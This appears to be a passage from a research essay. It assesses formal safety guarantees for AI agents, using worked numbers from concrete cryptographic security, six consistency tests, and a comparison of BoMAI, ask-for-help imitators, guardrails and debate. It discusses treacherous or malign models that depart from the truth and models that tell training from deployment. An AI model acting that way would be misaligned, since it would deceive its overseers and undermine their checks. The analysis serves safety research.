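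*A Survey of Results on the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Number Generator* gives their formula. Let L(n) be the estimated number of clock cycles it takes to factor an n-bit number. Suppose the generator produces M outputs with j bits per step, and ε is the attacker's advantage over guessing. The guarantee covers attackers that run for at most

L(n) / (36 × n × log2(n) × D²) − 2^(2j+9) × n × D⁴

clock cycles, where D is (2^j − 1) × M/ε. In the survey's example, j is 5, M is 2^20 (about a million) and ε is 1/2, so D is about 65 million. Even without the subtraction, the guarantee is empty or weak at common sizes:

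| Size of N | Estimated clock cycles to factor N | Longest attack covered, before the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 768 bits | 2^68 | A quarter of a clock cycle |
| 1,024 bits | 2^78 | About 240 clock cycles |
| 2,048 bits | 2^108 | About 40 seconds at 3 GHz |
| 6,800 bits | 2^185 | 2^111 clock cycles |

According to the survey, covering attacks of 2^100 cycles in this example takes 6,800 bits. (As the survey prints the formula, the subtracted term is about 2^136 at that size, which would cancel even this guarantee, so anyone who wants to rely on the figure should check it first.)

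Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who study the practical value of security proofs, made this generator a well-known example of a proof that guarantees nothing at recommended sizes. Someone who takes log log N literally, with logarithms to base 2, would output nine bits per step for a 768-bit N. For ten million outputs and an advantage of 1%, the formula then covers only attackers that run for at most about −2^192 clock cycles, which excludes every attacker because running time can't be negative.

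A negative number here means only that the proof gives no reason to trust the generator at that size, not that there is an attack on it. Concrete security also relies on an unproved input, L(n), which is extrapolated from the best factoring results so far and has the same role as the prior weight w in the Bayesian bounds.

Cryptographers can usually solve this problem by using longer keys. With ordinary long multiplication, a squaring takes about 78 times as long at 6,800 bits as at 768 and yields five bits instead of nine, so each output bit takes about 140 times as long. But the estimated work needed to factor N rises by a factor of about 2^117. Security improves so much faster than computing time rises that the limit is a fair guide to the security a user can achieve, though not to the key size they need. The theorems for AI agents are seldom this favorable. For the imitator that asks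 for help, the bound on requests rises much faster than the permitted risk falls.

### Six tests

The tests below combine the objections of Christiano, Wei Dai and Hubinger with the cryptographers' habit of plugging in numbers. This combination is new and is not an established standard.

*Do both claims use the same limits, in the same order?* Suppose an agent has n episodes of experience, and a guardrail spends m units of computation checking each of its actions. More experience gives the agent more ways past the guardrail, so the chance of harm is n/(n + m). Its usefulness is n/(n + 1,000) of the maximum. If m goes to infinity first, the chance of harm is zero for any n. If n goes to infinity first, the agent becomes perfectly useful and certain to do harm. One paper could prove that the agent is safe in the limit and another that it is useful in the limit, with each paper using a different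 limit.

The claims are compatible only if m grows with n. Setting m to 99n keeps the risk at 1%, and at n = 9,000 the agent reaches 90% of its maximum usefulness with 891,000 units of computation per action. An author can find a failure of this test by writing out both theorems and looking for a quantity that stays fixed in one and goes to infinity in the other.

*Is there a setting at which risk and cost are both acceptable?* The test fails if the smallest setting a regulator would allow is larger than the largest a buyer would pay for. It can also fail in practice if nobody can find the right setting without trying dangerous ones. Dai asked whether the first version of BoMAI had any β that was both safe and good enough for hard questions. With a very small β, the agent's most probable world-model would predict random bits for a long time, making the agent useless but not dangerous. A larger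 β would make it intelligent sooner but might make it unsafe.

Cohen suggested starting with a low β and raising it gradually. Dai replied that people could still raise it too far unless they knew how wide the safe range was. Cohen then proposed leaving β at a safe value. Once the agent had enough data for human-level performance, its designers would exclude world-models that used too little computation, and raise that minimum a little in each episode until the agent performed well. The proposal assumes that a malign model always needs more computation than the corresponding benign one, by at least some constant factor. The designers would then have to know that factor, much as they had to know the width of the safe range under the first proposal.

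*Is harm bounded over the agent's whole life?* An analysis fails this test if its theorem still holds after someone adds the reward-ending button or replaces the agent's first N steps. The bound should also include harm from waiting. Many proofs treat a request for help as harmless, but Christiano asked what would happen if all the safe systems stopped to ask at once. If 10,000 copies of an agent share 50 mentors and all encounter something unfamiliar at the same time, each mentor has 200 requests to answer.

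*Are the constants small enough to matter?* The analyses fail this test if realistic numbers give a bound that no agent could violate, such as more requests for help than there are steps, or an attacker with a negative running time. It helps to check whether the bound depends on an unknown prior weight directly or only through its logarithm. In the thread on inner alignment, Christiano suggested that if models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising if the intended model took 100 bits more to describe than a treacherous one. That difference would make a linear bound useless but would hardly change a logarithmic one.

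Cohen answered that the linear case was unrealistic, at least at first. He expected most wrong models to mispredict almost any real observation, so the agent would discard at least half of them at a time. Christiano accepted that this might hold for a while, but said the practical argument then depends on that step rather than on the theorem, so that step needs to be proved.

*Do both claims use the same environments, assumptions and comparator?* Kosoy suggested training a predictor only on artificial environments, drawn at random from a broad range. If the real world were like one more draw from that range, the predictor couldn't tell training from deployment. Testing it in n such environments would then reduce its chance of failure to about 1/n. Hubinger objected that a competitive system would need text from the internet, which would let it work out the date and whether it was still in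 training. He expected the safety argument to hold only for the artificial data, while the usefulness would come from the internet text.

Kosoy thought her predictor could be competitive because it could use the artificial data to discover a better way of learning, but this was not settled. An author can look for the same problem by listing every data source, assumption and comparator in the safety claim and the competitiveness claim, then crossing out those that appear in both. Each remaining item needs an argument.

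*Does the proof still hold under the approximations that make the agent practical to run?* An author should mark every line of the proof that uses an exact calculation or a complete set of hypotheses, then check whether the approximate version still satisfies it. For example, the imitator needs several of the most probable models, but gradient descent produces one. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, but Hubinger expected networks trained in the same way to behave very similarly. If each of five networks misses a danger 10% of the time, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always make the same errors.

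Some theorists say their algorithm isn't yet the one people would run. The speaker in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk about a different debate algorithm, calls that algorithm "not yet practical" but hopes that ideas from it, such as where to add randomness, will improve debates in practice. Those improvements would need separate evidence.

### The tests applied to five results

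| Test | BoMAI | Imitator that asks for help | 2025 agent, Plaut and colleagues | Bayesian guardrail that keeps plausible hypotheses | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same quantity, same order | Partly; only safety needs β to go to zero | Yes; one run and one α | Yes; both depend on T | No usefulness bound | Yes; both depend on ρ and depth |
| An acceptable setting | Unknown | In the toy run, for acts the mentor never takes | Perhaps, with one or two dimensions | Not in the bandit, at the guaranteed setting | Unknown |
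| Harm bounded over the whole life | No | Yes | Yes, as part of regret | Yes | No; it covers only the equilibrium |
| Useful constants | No | For never-events, but not for requests | Unstated | Depends on a guess at w | Not in the published bounds |
| Same conditions | No; only safety needs the memory assumption | Yes | Yes | No usefulness claim to compare | Partly; usefulness also needs stable arguments |
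| Proof survives approximation | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Partly; a small enough Bob exists, but training may not find him |

The safety and competitiveness claims for Plaut and colleagues' agent match best, because both cover the same run and the same mentor. Its weakness is the number of dimensions, which a buyer can estimate for a given task before building anything. BoMAI does worst, even though it assumes an especially secure environment. The guardrail fails in a different way, with blanks where nobody has proved anything about how many useful actions it allows.

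Measurement can replace a loose constant for frequent events, as it did for the imitator's requests, but it can't easily replace a missing bound on rare, irreversible harm. A developer choosing among these designs should therefore give more weight to a whole-life bound than to a good rate for requests.

None of the five has a full proof for the version that would be practical to run. Neither better constants nor faster convergence of the ideal agent would change that.

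### Looking for an acceptable setting

Kosoy sketched a rule in the inner-alignment thread that is simple enough to test with numbers. An agent predicts which of two actions its mentor would take, using hypotheses that each make a definite prediction. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. It first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ, then discards any that makes a wrong prediction.

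At each step, the agent adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses behind each action. If one action leads by more than ε, the malign hypotheses can't have changed the result, and the agent takes that action. Otherwise it asks. (Suppose also that it never asks when all the remaining hypotheses agree.)

We can bound the number of questions. While the remaining weight is above 2ε, the two sides are close enough that each answer eliminates at least a quarter of that weight. If ε is 1%, this takes at most 14 questions. After that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so at most 2ε/δ more questions are needed. The ratio r = ε/δ therefore determines how much help the agent needs. Christiano pointed out that it also determines how much compute the agent needs. Efficient systems probably run one hypothesis most of the time, and this rule would multiply the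 compute they use by about r.

| Ratio r | Questions, at most | Mentor's time, at one minute each | Computing cost, compared with running one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 34 minutes | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 2,014 | 34 hours | 1,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2 million | 17 working years | 1 million times |
| 2^100 | 2.5 × 10^30 | Impossible | 10^30 times |

Take a buyer who would pay for 40 hours of a mentor's time and up to ten times the computation of a rival system, and who wants at least 99% confidence that the guarantee applies. The mentor's time would allow a ratio of almost 1,200, but the computing budget allows only 10. (Christiano expected the number of questions to grow with the square of r if the mentor acts partly at random. That would still be manageable at a ratio of 10.)

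An acceptable setting exists if the malign hypotheses together have at most ten times the weight of the true one. Cohen's best guess was that this condition holds. He expected the honest model to be simpler, because a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. He gave "significant probability" to the malign hypotheses having at least 2^100 times the weight of the true one.

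If that means even 10%, the buyer can be at most 90% confident at any setting they can afford, and the search fails. More of the mentor's time wouldn't help. The buyer would need strong evidence that the ratio is small. If it turned out to be above 10, they would also need a way to test many hypotheses for little more than the cost of testing one.
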